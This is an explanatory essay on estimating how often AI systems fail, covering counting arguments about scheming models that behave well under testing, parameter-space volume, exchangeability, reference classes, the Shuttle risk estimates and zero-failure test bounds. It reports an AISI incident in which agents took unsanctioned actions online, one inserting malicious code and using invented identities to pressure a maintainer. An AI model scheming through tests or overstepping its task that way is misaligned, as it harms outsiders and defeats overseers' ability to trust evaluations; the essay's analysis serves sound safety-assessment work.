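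Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, proposed weighting programs by simplicity in the discussion of the essay. He imagined programs written as endless strings of random bits. If a program needs only the first n bits, the rest can be anything, so 1/2ⁿ of all strings encode it. Each extra bit it needs halves that share. A general rule for addition takes far fewer bits than a table of memorised answers, so this measure correctly predicts that networks will learn to add.

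Hubinger argues that the same measure could still favour schemers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that specifying the developers' intended goal takes 30 bits, specifying that the model has some long-term goal takes 20, and specifying which one takes 15 more. The intended goal then has 2⁵ = 32 times the share of any particular long-term goal. But if every long-term goal leads to scheming, the last 15 bits can be anything, and schemers together have 2¹⁰, or about 1,000, times the share of the intended goal. If specifying "some long-term goal" took 40 bits instead of 20, the intended goal would have the larger share by the same factor. The result therefore depends on lengths that nobody has measured in a real network, and Hubinger calls his division of a model into separate parts unrealistic.

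One of the essay's authors replied that giving short programs exponentially more probability is an assumption about what is likely, not indifference, and questioned whether reasoning about idealised computer programs applies to neural networks at all. Both points seem right, although the first supports Hubinger's practice of stating the assumption as a formula.

Carlsmith complains that discussions of simplicity are often vague. The word can mean the length of a program in some language or the number of parameters a network uses to represent something. Some people even use "simpler" to mean "more probable", which makes the argument circular. Carlsmith also doubts that a simpler goal saves much capacity. If 1% of a trillion-parameter model's capacity stores 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty, each concept takes up only a millionth of the total. A capable model also has to understand what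 its developers reward, so using that concept as its goal may take almost no extra capacity.

*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) compares the choice of measure to Bertrand's problem of the random chord. A commenter replied that the choice hardly matters, because friendly goals would have a tiny share under almost any measure that didn't include a lot of specific information in their favour. The essay's author answered with an example from biology. Of all the possible DNA sequences that would produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse, only a tiny fraction would give it legs, yet natural selection has produced legs many times. Developers also put a lot of specific information into training when they choose the examples and rewards. The two sides disagree about how much of that information affects a model's behaviour outside training.

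### Volume in parameter space

Before training, developers set a network's parameters to random values drawn from a known distribution, usually a bell curve or a uniform range for each parameter. Any region of parameter space, meaning any set of possible settings, therefore has a definite probability of containing the starting network. This probability measures the region's volume under the starting distribution. Like a die's probabilities, it comes from the process that produces the outcome, not from ignorance about which outcome is more likely.

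Some functions occupy far more volume in parameter space than others, because many parameter settings can produce the same outputs. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) cites earlier work which found that randomly initialised networks compute very simple functions. That could explain why trained networks generalise, if gradient descent mostly ends up in the largest high-scoring regions. This idea is known as the volume hypothesis.

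In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) ran an early test of whether training by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual method, resembles randomly sampling networks that fit the training examples. For each estimate, they trained between 10,000 and a million networks from different random starts, stopping each one when it classified every training example correctly. They recorded each network's answers on a test set and counted how often each pattern of answers appeared. They then compared these frequencies with the probability that a randomly drawn network that fitted the training examples would give the same answers. The two were close enough for them to conclude that gradient descent behaves, to a first approximation, like random sampling. But a pattern that training produces less than once in a million runs will probably not appear in the counts.

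Scherlis and Belrose separate what volume contributes from what training adds. If A and B are two regions where networks score well in training,

P(training ends in A) / P(training ends in B) = (volume of A / volume of B) × (density in A / density in B)

The density of a region is the average factor by which training changes the probability of ending at a point in it, relative to the starting distribution. Under the strongest form of the volume hypothesis, two regions with the same training score have the same density, so their relative probability depends only on their volumes. Scherlis and Belrose think this is probably false for real networks. Under a weaker form, the volume ratio only has more influence than the density ratio.

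### How Scherlis and Belrose estimated volumes

Their method starts from a trained network and measures how far its parameters can move before its behaviour changes. It picks a random direction in parameter space and searches for the distance r at which the network's predictions differ from the original's by a set amount. For most of the results, this amount was an average of 0.01 nats of KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For a language model, this means roughly that the altered network assigns, on average, about 1% less probability to each word the original would write. If all points in the space count equally, the volume of the neighbourhood within these distances is proportional to the average of rⁿ over all directions, where n is the number of parameters. The method can also weight the points by the starting distribution.

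The exponent makes this average very hard to estimate. In a network with 31 million parameters, a direction in which r is 1% longer contributes about 10¹³⁴⁰⁰⁰ times as much. A few directions therefore dominate the average, and a random sample will almost certainly miss them. Scherlis and Belrose sampled more often from directions in which behaviour changes slowly, using information that common training software already stores, and corrected the average for the uneven sampling. This raised the estimates, but they are probably still too low, by an unknown amount. The chance of overestimating the volume by a factor of 10ᵐ is at most 1 in 10ᵐ, so a large overestimate is very unlikely and the result serves as a lower bound.

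They tried the method on a network with 4,810 parameters that reads handwritten digits, an image classifier with 3.4 million, and Pythia 31M, a very small language model. They estimated that a network drawn at random from Pythia's starting distribution would have about a 1 in 10 to the power of 360 million chance of behaving like the trained model. This estimate depends heavily on the threshold, because volume grew roughly as the threshold to the power n/2, where n is the number of parameters. Doubling the threshold to 0.02 nats would multiply the probability by about 10 to the power of 4.7 million.

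Comparisons between networks measured in the same way are more informative. Pythia's volume shrank during training, as expected if the network was learning more complex behaviour. Scherlis and Belrose also poisoned an image classifier so that it would generalise badly. Its volume was larger than the normal version's for much of training, but became smaller after about 30,000 steps, around the time the poisoned network began to overfit. The difference was visible even on data not used in the poisoning. These results fit the volume hypothesis, but Scherlis and Belrose say more research is needed to confirm or refute any particular version of it.

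### From volumes to a failure rate

Estimating the chance that training produces a harmful model would require the total volume of all the high-scoring networks that are harmful and of all those that are not. Scherlis and Belrose measured the neighbourhoods of individual networks, and nobody knows how many such neighbourhoods of each kind there are. Their estimates are also too rough for this purpose. For Pythia, an error of one part in a million in the exponent would change the probability by a factor of 10³⁶⁰. Even with exact volumes, we would still need to work out the effect of training. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) calculates the average output of networks with random parameters and has a similar limitation, because its method has good guarantees only before training begins.

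A neighbourhood can also contain networks with very different failure rates. Suppose that an altered network matches the original except in one context in 10,000, where it gives the original's next word almost no probability and the divergence is 50 nats. The average divergence over all contexts is 0.005 nats, half the threshold, so the two networks count as behaving alike. If the altered network produces something harmful in those rare contexts, it could fail 100 more times than the original in a million single-response trials. Methods that estimate rare failures from a model's internal activations avoid some of these problems by studying the finished network directly.

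Suppose nonetheless that a reliable measure gave a probability c that training produces a schemer. If p₁ is the failure rate of a schemer in use and p₀ the failure rate of any other model, the expected failure rate is

c p₁ + (1 − c) p₀

If c is 25%, as Carlsmith estimates, and a schemer causes harm in 1 conversation in 1,000, the first term alone gives 250 expected failures a day at one million conversations a day. If c is 0.1%, the upper limit suggested by Belrose and Pope, it gives one. But the rate of 1 in 1,000 is invented, and it can't be derived by counting goals or measuring the volume of parameter space. The expected number is also misleading for a single model, which either is a schemer that causes about 1,000 failures a day or isn't a schemer.

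The value of c would matter most for failures that testing can't reveal. If a schemer behaved perfectly in every test, 3,000 conversations without a failure would leave an assessor's 25% estimate that the model is a schemer almost unchanged. The same 3,000 conversations would be good evidence against an ordinary fault that affects 1 conversation in 1,000 whether or not anyone is testing. An assessor can use that evidence without knowing anything about the volume of parameter space.

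## When observed frequencies carry over to new cases

To use 3,000 clean conversations as evidence about the next million, an assessor has to connect the results of past trials with those of future ones. One way is to define probability as frequency, as the logician John Venn did in the nineteenth century when he wrote of the share of boys among births that "probability is nothing but that proportion". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* calls this view finite frequentism. Like Laplace's definition, it counts every case equally, but it counts actual outcomes instead of possible ones.

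By this definition, an assistant that passed all its 3,000 test conversations has a failure rate of exactly zero in that class of trials, and an assistant that nobody has used has no failure rate at all. The definition also implies that a coin tossed once has a probability of heads of either 0 or 1, and that any coin tossed an odd number of times is biased. Even a fair coin has less than a 0.1% chance of landing heads exactly half the time in a million tosses.

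Later frequentists, including Hans Reichenbach and Richard von Mises, defined probability as the value that the frequency would approach if the trials went on forever. This allows a fair coin to have a probability of 1/2 whatever its first few tosses show. But nobody sees an infinite sequence, and any finite record is compatible with any limit. The limit also depends on the order of the trials. In their usual order, half of the whole numbers are even, but listing them as 1, 3, 5, 2, 7, 9, 11, 4 and so on puts an even number in every fourth place, so the share of even numbers approaches 1/4. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that finite frequencies should be evidence for a probability, but not conclusive evidence. An assessor still needs a reason to treat them as evidence about future trials.

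### Exchangeability and de Finetti's theorem

The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti found a reason to apply observed frequencies to new cases in the judgement that the order of the trials carries no information. An assessor treats trials as exchangeable if they give every ordering of the same results the same probability. Poirier (2010), in *Exchangeability, Representation Theorems, and Subjectivity*, gives the example of three trials with results of 0 or 1. If the trials are exchangeable, the sequences 011, 101 and 110 are equally probable. Exchangeability doesn't make failure as likely as success, or two failures as likely as one.

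De Finetti's representation theorem says that if an endless sequence of pass-or-fail trials is exchangeable, the assessor's probabilities are the same as if someone had first drawn a failure rate p from some distribution F and then run independent trials at that rate. In a formula,

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = ∫₀¹ pˢ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˢ dF(p)

where each x is 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass, and s is the number of failures. The integral averages the probability of the results over all possible failure rates, weighted by F, which is the assessor's prior. The theorem proves that this prior exists, so an assessor who accepts exchangeability has one, even without ever having thought about it.

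Exchangeable trials need not be independent. For the earlier assessor, who thought failure rates of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in a million were equally likely, F has only two values, and the chance that the first conversation fails is about 1 in 2,000. After 3,000 passes, the chance that the next one fails drops to about 1 in 21,000. The assessor learns from testing because earlier results change the probability of later ones. If the assessor knew the rate in advance and treated the trials as independent, the 3,000 passes would not change the probability that the next conversation fails.

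The theorem also explains the puzzle about Keynes's urn. Treating every pattern of results as equally likely puts all the weight of F on p = 1/2, so test results can't change the estimate. Treating every total as equally likely, an assumption that Poirier traces to Thomas Bayes, makes F uniform. Both assumptions make the trials exchangeable, so exchangeability justifies learning from counts only if F allows for more than one failure rate. The assessor has to choose F on other grounds.

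The sequence has to be one that could continue indefinitely. Suppose someone draws both balls from an urn that holds one black and one white. The draws are exchangeable because both orders are equally likely. But the colours always differ, which no average of independent trials can guarantee. With a million conversations a day, this restriction makes little practical difference.

De Finetti thought p was a useful fiction and famously remarked, "Probability does not exist". An engineer can use the theorem without sharing this view, by treating F as uncertainty about a real failure rate.

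### A symmetry that data can contradict

Estimating a failure rate from observed failures thus also depends on a judgement of symmetry. The principle of indifference treats outcomes such as a pass and a failure as equally likely, whereas exchangeability treats trials alike, so that the 17th conversation is no more likely to fail than the 2,900th. But people can also judge trials to be exchangeable out of ignorance. In a statistics textbook that Poirier quotes, Andrew Gelman and colleagues write that, in general, the less we know about a problem, the more confidently we can claim exchangeability. An assessor who doesn't know that the developer changed the safety filter halfway through the test has no reason to distinguish the two halves, even though the change may have greatly affected the failure rate.

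A tester can better justify judging the trials to be alike by drawing each test input at random from the same collection and leaving the system unchanged. This procedure makes the trials alike, much as the manufacture of a die makes its faces alike.

The results can also count against exchangeability. Suppose four of the 3,000 conversations fail, all among the last 300. If the trials are exchangeable, the failures are equally likely to fall in any four positions, and the chance that all four fall in the last 300 is about 1 in 10,000. If the assessor had planned to check the last 300 before seeing the results, this would be strong evidence that something changed during the test.

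*Testing exchangeability* (Ramdas, Ruf and colleagues, 2021) introduces a test that an assessor can check after every trial. It compares the hypothesis that the chance of failure depends on whether the previous trial failed with the hypothesis that every trial has the same failure rate. The test divides the probability of the results so far under the first hypothesis, averaged over many versions of it, by their probability under the best-fitting constant rate. If the trials are exchangeable, this ratio has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, however many trials are run. A ratio of 20 is therefore a reason to stop and reject exchangeability.

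No test can detect every violation of exchangeability. In an example from Ramdas and colleagues, the first coin in a sequence has a different bias from all the others. The sequence isn't exchangeable, but one toss of that coin is too little evidence to show it. A run of 3,000 passes with no failures can't reveal a violation either, because it looks the same in any order. The assessor would have to check something other than pass or fail, such as the length of each conversation or a score for how close each response came to being harmful. *Betting on Moments* (2026) describes a test for more general data that measures how unusual each new observation is compared with the earlier ones. An imaginary gambler starts with one unit of money and bets that these measurements will depart from the pattern that exchangeability predicts. A large profit is evidence against exchangeability and triggers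 a warning.

For a forecast, the test conversations and the future ones must be exchangeable as a single group. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that statistical extrapolation assumes the future will be like the past, and that engineers have to check for effects that build up over time, such as stored data or growing exposure to attackers. An assistant that remembers old conversations could pass tests that use only new conversations but fail after months with the same user. At release, there is no future data to test the assumption against, and the mix of inputs may later change.

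### The reference class problem

Even when the records are good, an assessor has to decide which cases to count. Those cases form the reference class, and any one case belongs to many such classes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a man who wants to know his probability of living to 80. He belongs to the classes of males, non-smokers and philosophy professors, and the share of people who reach 80 probably differs in each. Von Mises held that the probability of death has no meaning for a single person. Reichenbach instead recommended using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist.

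The philosopher Alan Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that the problem also affects versions of the classical and subjectivist interpretations of probability, among others. People often treat it as a problem only for those who define probability as frequency. For the classical interpretation, it is the partition problem. An assessor who works with degrees of belief also has to decide which records should influence those beliefs.

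A new assistant has at least four candidate reference classes. The figures in the table are invented, on the assumption that the developer could identify every failure.

| Reference class | How it resembles the new version's use | Data |
|---|---|---|
| The new version's own tests | Same model, but testers chose the inputs | 3,000 conversations, no failures |
| The previous version in use | Real users, but a different model | 180 million conversations, 900 failures |
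| The model family in use | Same developer and similar training, but older models | A very large number of conversations, but only four versions |
| All deployed AI systems | Some shared technology, but very different tasks and users | Many reported failures, but no count of total uses |

The previous version failed 900 times, a rate of one failure per 200,000 conversations. Chance variation makes that rate uncertain by only about 7% either way. The assessor could make the class more relevant by counting only conversations about medicine. If these account for a tenth of the conversations and a tenth of the failures, 90 failures remain and the uncertainty rises to about 21%. Counting only medical conversations in Portuguese might leave nine failures and an uncertainty of 67%. If the assessor then counts only those in which the user spoke aloud, perhaps one failure is left, and the frequency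 is almost useless.

But this precision applies only to the old model. Estimating how much a new version's rate will differ requires data on changes between versions, so each version counts as a single case. Suppose the four versions in the family failed once in 20,000, 50,000, 40,000 and 200,000 conversations. That gives only three changes, in which the rate fell by a factor of 2.5, rose by a quarter and then fell by a factor of five. If the next change is within this range, the new version will fail somewhere between once in 160,000 conversations and once in a million. Three changes are weak evidence that the next one will be within the range, even if each rate was measured over many millions of conversations.

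If the reference class is all deployed AI systems, the assessor can't calculate a frequency, because public reports of harm rarely include the number of uses that went well. The class still provides useful examples of what can go wrong.

*Resolving the reference class problem at scale* argues that statistical methods can efficiently reduce the reference class problem for someone who makes many predictions at once, though they can't solve it for an individual case. These methods could help a developer predict which of a million daily conversations are most likely to fail. They help much less with estimating the overall failure rate of one new version, because that version is a single case.

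### The Space Shuttle estimates

The dispute over the Space Shuttle's safety shows how much the choice of records can matter. The shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. The physicist Richard Feynman discussed the Shuttle's safety in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the presidential commission's report on the accident. He found that estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle and its crew ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher figures, and NASA's management gave the lowest. At 1 in 100,000, he noted, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

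NASA management gave little weight to the record of other rockets. IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989) quotes Will Willoughby, NASA's former head of reliability, as saying "Statistics don't count for anything". The Los Angeles Times' *Although Safer, Space Shuttle Is Still a Risky Ride* reports that when the Shuttle first flew in 1981, the agency assured the public that it was as safe as a Boeing 747. NASA officials argued that the failure rates of uncrewed rockets didn't apply because, with people on board, "the probability of mission success is necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether this meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be. He also noticed that the officials were themselves relying on history when they cited NASA's high degree of past success.

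He started from a count by Louis Ullian, the range safety officer, who had studied all earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets, the type used in the Shuttle's two boosters. Of nearly 2,900 flights, 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25. Feynman then adjusted the figure in steps:

1. The count included the first few flights of new designs, when engineers were still finding and fixing errors. For mature rockets, he thought 1 in 50 more reasonable.
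2. With special care in choosing and inspecting parts, a rate below 1 in 100 might be possible, but 1 in 1,000 was probably out of reach with the technology of the time.
3. Because each Shuttle had two boosters, he doubled the rate per rocket to get the rate per flight. At 1 in 100 per rocket, the boosters alone would cause a failure on about 1 flight in 50.

Only the first figure, 1 in 25, came from a count of flights. The others applied to narrower and more relevant classes, but Feynman gave no number of flights for them. NASA's officials reasonably argued that a crewed vehicle gets more care than an ordinary rocket, and Feynman allowed for this too. But his adjustments lowered the rate by a factor of about four, while theirs lowered it by a factor of 4,000 without evidence that care could achieve so much.

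The Shuttle's liquid-fuel main engines had about 16 serious failures in 250,000 seconds of operation. A mission used each engine for about 500 seconds, so this was about 1 serious failure per 31 engine-missions. But 13 of the failures came in the first half of that time and only three in the second, which lowered the rate to about 1 in 83. Feynman allowed for the repairs and guessed that there would be at least one unexpected serious failure in the next 250,000 seconds, or at least 1 per 500 engine-missions. Not every such failure would destroy the Shuttle, but it had three engines, so he concluded that the risk to a mission could not be put below 1 in 500, even before adding the risk from known problems.

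Other estimates for the engines varied just as widely. Management again claimed 1 in 100,000. Engineers at the manufacturer, Rocketdyne, estimated 1 in 10,000, those at NASA's Marshall centre 1 in 300, and an independent consultant thought 1 or 2 in 100 was reasonable. Feynman concluded that the chance of failure for the whole Shuttle was "of the order of a percent", and added that it was difficult to be more accurate.

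He also criticised how officials interpreted the Shuttle's earlier flights. Hot gas had eroded the rubber seals in the boosters on several missions without causing a disaster, and officials took those successes as evidence of safety. Feynman compared this to Russian roulette, where surviving the first shot is little comfort for the next. Someone who counted only lost Shuttles would have recorded those missions as successes, but each one showed that the seals weren't working as designed. NASA also changed what counted as an engine failure. American aviation regulators counted a cracked turbine blade as a failure, but NASA came to count only a completely broken one, and by that definition no engine had failed.

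The New York Times (2005) reported that NASA had lost two Shuttles in 113 flights by July 2005. NASA flew 22 more without a loss before retiring the fleet in 2011, so the final record was 2 losses in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68. The chance of two or more losses in 135 flights would have been about 1 in a million if the true rate had been 1 in 100,000, and 39% if it had been 1 in 100.

Feynman wrote after the first loss, so the fairest test of his estimate is the later flights. Challenger's last flight was the programme's 25th, and 110 more followed. At a rate of 1 in 100, one would expect 1.1 losses in those flights, and there was one. But a single loss is also compatible with rates several times higher or lower. In that loss, in 2003, foam insulation from the external fuel tank damaged the wing of the orbiter Columbia, which broke up on its return. Feynman's component records didn't cover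 this cause, and he had written that nobody had examined the orbiter or the tank as closely as the boosters and engines.

The 135 flights weren't exchangeable either, because NASA kept changing the Shuttle. *Shuttle Risk Progression* used NASA's final risk model and 30 years of flight experience to recalculate the risk at earlier milestones. According to collectSPACE, a space history website, it found that the Shuttle had become ten times safer since its first flight. That result depends on NASA's model, since two losses are far too few to measure a tenfold change. If it is right, 1 in 68 is an average that understates the risk of the early flights and overstates that of the last ones. John Shannon, who managed the Shuttle programme, said there had been no way to know the real risk at the time.

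### Predecessors with different abilities

The Shuttle case is a good argument for starting with the record of predecessors, even a crude one. Ullian's raw count, doubled for two boosters, gives a failure on about 1 flight in 12. That is five to six times the final loss rate, whereas management's figure was about 1,500 times too low. Likewise, if an assistant failed once in 200,000 conversations and its developer claims that the next one will fail once in ten million, the developer should have to explain the fiftyfold improvement.

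A predecessor's record also contains failures that 3,000 pre-release test conversations would almost certainly miss, because real users often ask for things that no tester thought of. A new version usually has many of the same users and safeguards, and much of the same training data. If only a small part of the system has changed, ignoring the predecessor's 180 million conversations would waste most of the available evidence.

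Bloomfield and Rushby describe a similar use of experience in conventional engineering, which they call bootstrapping. Engineers first justify confidence in the system for a short period with few copies in use. A year without failures then helps to justify the next year with more copies. The safety researcher Philip Koopman objects that this exposes early users to greater risk, though he accepts the method if there was good reason for confidence at the start. Bloomfield and Rushby reply that bootstrapping is ethical if even the initial risk is tolerable. But they require engineers to deal with software updates, since an update can make past behaviour a poor guide to future behaviour. This problem is much worse when an AI developer replaces the whole model every few months than when a developer fixes a few lines of code.

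The old record is least relevant when a new version can do things that its predecessor couldn't, because people then use it for tasks that the record doesn't cover. Bloomfield and Rushby argue in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2024) that safety is a property of a system in its environment, because that is where harm occurs. American regulators therefore certify aircraft, engines and propellers, but not flight software on its own. By the same reasoning, a good record in answering questions doesn't show that a model is safe when it can send emails and move money, even if the model has hardly changed.

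A small share of new tasks can account for most failures. Suppose 99% of the new assistant's conversations are of the old kind and still fail once in 200,000, while 1% are long tasks that the old version couldn't attempt and fail once in 1,000. At one million conversations a day, the old kind produces about five failures and the new kind ten. An assessor who applied the old rate to every conversation would expect five failures a day instead of 15, and another 180 million conversations with the old version wouldn't correct the error.

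An update can also make a system safer on old tasks, as it did for GPT-5 in difficult mental-health conversations. It makes sense to use the predecessor's record for the tasks it covers, adjust it for known changes as Feynman did, and estimate the failure rate on new tasks separately. That separate estimate requires testing the new version, and if only 1% of a 3,000-conversation test consists of new tasks, it will be based on just 30 trials.

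## What a test without failures shows

If an assistant passes all 30 of its trials on a new kind of task, its failure rate on that task could still be nearly 10%. At a failure rate of 9.5%, the chance of 30 passes in a row is 5%, and at any higher rate the chance is smaller. The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than 9.5%. This figure is called the zero-failure bound, the highest failure rate compatible with a test without failures at a given confidence level.

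### The rule of three

To find the bound for n trials, we set the chance of a clean test to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so np is about 3 and

p ≈ 3/n

James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand explained this "rule of three" to doctors in their 1983 paper *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* In 1995, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues repeated it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* for surgeons, some of whom were claiming no deaths or even no complications in their keyhole operations. Eypasch and colleagues recommended the rule for samples of more than 30 patients. At 30 it gives 10% instead of the exact 9.5%, and at 3,000 the difference is negligible.

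For the assistant that passed 3,000 test conversations, the upper bound on the failure rate is 1 in 1,000. At one million conversations a day, a failure rate at that bound would mean about 1,000 failures a day. A different confidence level changes the 3 in the formula.

| Confidence level | Bound for n passes | Bound after 3,000 passes | Failures a day at the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69/n | 1 in 4,300 | 230 |
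| 90% | 2.3/n | 1 in 1,300 | 770 |
| 95% | 3.0/n | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 99% | 4.6/n | 1 in 650 | 1,500 |
| 99.9% | 6.9/n | 1 in 430 | 2,300 |

The bound depends only on the number of passes and the confidence level. An assistant that never fails and one that fails once in 10,000 conversations get the same bound if both pass the same test. The bound is therefore a poor way to compare systems. If a developer tests the old version in 3,000 conversations and the new one in 500, and neither fails, the bounds are 1 in 1,000 and 6 in 1,000. That difference comes entirely from the size of the tests.

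Combining upper bounds can also overstate the risk. Suppose a reviewer sorts failures into nine kinds and finds none of any kind in 3,000 conversations. The rule of three bounds the rate of each kind at 1 in 1,000. These bounds add up to 9 in 1,000, although the same test bounds the total rate at 1 in 1,000. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* criticises the rule of three because its pessimism compounds when people combine probabilities. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that a cautious upper bound can backfire when someone uses it in a later prediction or decision, and recommends using a full distribution based on prior knowledge instead.

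### When the count is above zero

If some trials fail, the tester can use the exact interval that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. For k failures in n trials, its upper limit is the failure rate at which k or fewer failures would occur 2.5% of the time, and its lower limit is the rate at which k or more would. Whatever the true rate is, the interval contains it in at least 95% of tests. With no failures, the lower limit is zero and the upper limit is about 3.7/n. This is higher than 3/n because the method allows only a 2.5% chance of error on each side.

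A common shortcut is to assume that the number of failures, k, follows a bell curve, which gives a range of roughly k ± 2√k. This works well for 100 failures, but for zero failures it gives 0 ± 0, which wrongly implies that the system never fails. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticizes earlier calculations for self-driving cars for using the bell curve, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes.

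In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran AI agents 122 times on a hacking exercise in simulated computer networks. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, says that in 10 of those runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the live internet. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to pressure the maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

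Ten runs out of 122 is 8.2%, with a Clopper-Pearson interval of 4.0% to 14.6%. But the runs involved seven models, which behaved very differently.

| Model | Runs with unsanctioned action | Observed rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 9 of 43 | 21% | 10% to 36% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 of 35 | 3% | 0.1% to 15% |
| Five other models | 0 of 44 | 0% | 0% to 8% |
| All seven | 10 of 122 | 8% | 4% to 15% |

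The 8% rate is an average over AISI's particular mix of models. If AISI had run Mythos 5 in every trial, the rate would probably have been much higher. The rate also depends on the test conditions. AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access and switched off the filters that developers use to block hacking. Some misconfigured prompts also led the agent to conclude wrongly that it could not solve the exercise without going beyond the intended task. AISI says it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is in other settings, so the 4% to 15% range can't be applied to a coding agent that a company buys for its staff.

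The unit of counting also matters. AISI catalogued 19 unsanctioned actions, but they occurred in only 10 of the 122 runs. Dividing 19 by 122 would therefore not give the proportion of runs, or of actions, that failed.

### Why a clean result says less about rarer failures

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this arithmetic to published safety tests for language models. One of the best known is AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests. If a model gives no harmful answers to them, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 0.57%, or 1 in 174.

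One can also start with a failure rate and calculate how many prompts a test needs. Kaur requires that a model with that rate have less than a 5% chance of completing the test without a failure. This takes 299 prompts for a rate of 1 in 100, 2,995 for 1 in 1,000 and 29,956 for 1 in 10,000. The largest of the eight test sets in the preprint has 2,100 prompts. A model that fails once in 1,000 prompts would pass a test of that size 12% of the time, and a test of 520 prompts 59% of the time.

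Kaur then asks how much a clean result should change anyone's mind about two possible rates. The measure is the likelihood ratio, which is the chance of the result at the higher rate divided by its chance at the lower one. For n passes it is

[(1 − p_high) / (1 − p_low)]ⁿ

A ratio of 1 means the result is no evidence either way. A ratio of 0.1 means the odds of the higher rate should fall by a factor of ten. Kaur usually compares a rate with half that rate, because a 50% reduction is the improvement most often claimed in safety reports. For 520 passes and rates of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, the ratio is 0.77. The table shows the same calculation for the 3,000 conversations.

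| Rates compared | Likelihood ratio after 3,000 passes | Probability of the higher rate, if it was 50% before |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 and 1 in 200 | 0.0000003 | 0.00003% |
| 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000 | 0.22 | 18% |
| 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 20,000 | 0.86 | 46% |
| 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 200,000 | 0.985 | 49.6% |

In the bottom row, a clean test is almost certain at both rates, so seeing one hardly helps to choose between them. A low rate is always hard to tell from half of it, but comparing the higher rate with a system that never fails makes little difference. For 1 in 10,000 against zero, the ratio is 0.74 instead of 0.86. The tester needs about half as many trials to reach the same ratio, but each tenfold drop in the failure rate still requires ten times as many.

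A test's limited budget caps how much any one result can change the odds. Kaur calls this cap the evidential ceiling and calculates it for a test with no failures. With at most 100,000 independent prompts, such a test cannot halve the odds that the failure rate is a given value below about 1 in 72,000 rather than half that value. Kaur concludes that developers should stop asking for larger tests of this kind for such rare harms and look for other evidence.

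A test without failures is strong evidence about common failures, sometimes stronger than a test with one failure. Suppose the possible rates are 1 in 100 and 1 in 200. The expected number of failures in 520 prompts is about five at the higher rate and between two and three at the lower. A single failure is fewer than either, so it favours the lower rate. If the possible rates are 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, a single failure favours the higher rate by a factor of 1.54. When the higher rate is double the lower, zero failures and one failure in 520 prompts are equally informative if the higher rate is about 1 in 750.

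The ceiling applies to a fixed list of prompts, and a skilled attacker may provide stronger evidence. Suppose a team of experts can draw harmful answers from a dangerous model in 90% of its campaigns, but from an acceptable model in only 10%. If one campaign fails, the likelihood ratio is 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11. Matching that with a fixed list would take roughly 4,400 prompts without a failure, if the dangerous model fails on 1 in 1,000 prompts and the acceptable one on 1 in 2,000. But if the team would also succeed against the acceptable model 85% of the time, five failed campaigns are weaker evidence than one by the first team. Kaur invented these percentages. To measure the 90% figure, a developer would have to try the team on a model known to be dangerous, and Kaur says that developers often build such models but almost never report the result. Even a very good team measures whether someone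 can make the model misbehave, not how often it fails in ordinary use.

Kaur acknowledges that the mathematics is elementary and goes back to Hanley and Lippman-Hand, and that the harm rates are assumptions. The figures of 299, 2,995 and 29,956 follow from the formula alone, so they hold whether or not those assumptions are right. But the assumptions do affect the claim that existing tests are adequate for common harms and far too small for rare catastrophic ones, because few developers have published the rates that would show which harms are common. In nine documents that developers had released about their models, Kaur found only one harm rate with exact numbers of both failures and trials.

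Comparing the failure rates of two versions takes more data than bounding the rate of one. Kaur calculates that a developer needs about 3,700 prompts per version for an 80% chance of detecting that the new version has halved a 1% failure rate, compared with 299 prompts to bound the rate of one version.

### Trials that fail together

All these calculations assume that the trials are independent. Testers often write a few hundred basic requests and make variants of each by changing the wording or the supposed speaker. A model that refuses one variant will probably refuse the others, so the tenth variant adds much less information than the first.

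The usual correction is the design effect,

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the average number of trials in a group and ρ is the correlation between trials in the same group. Dividing the number of trials by the design effect gives the effective sample size. If the 3,000 conversations consist of 300 requests with ten variants each, and ρ is 0.1, the design effect is 1.9. The test is then worth about 1,580 independent conversations, and the bound rises from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 530. If ρ is 1, so that all ten variants always give the same result, the test is worth 300 conversations and the bound is 1 in 100.

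Kaur cautions that putting the effective sample size into the binomial formula is only approximate. A beta-binomial model, in which each group has its own failure rate, is more principled. With ρ at 0.1, it gives a bound of about 1 in 700 for the same 300 groups, so the binomial formula's bound on the failure rate is somewhat too high in this case. Both methods need a value for ρ, which can't be estimated from a test without failures because every result is the same, within groups and between them. The tester has to take ρ from an earlier test with some failures or assume a high value to be safe.

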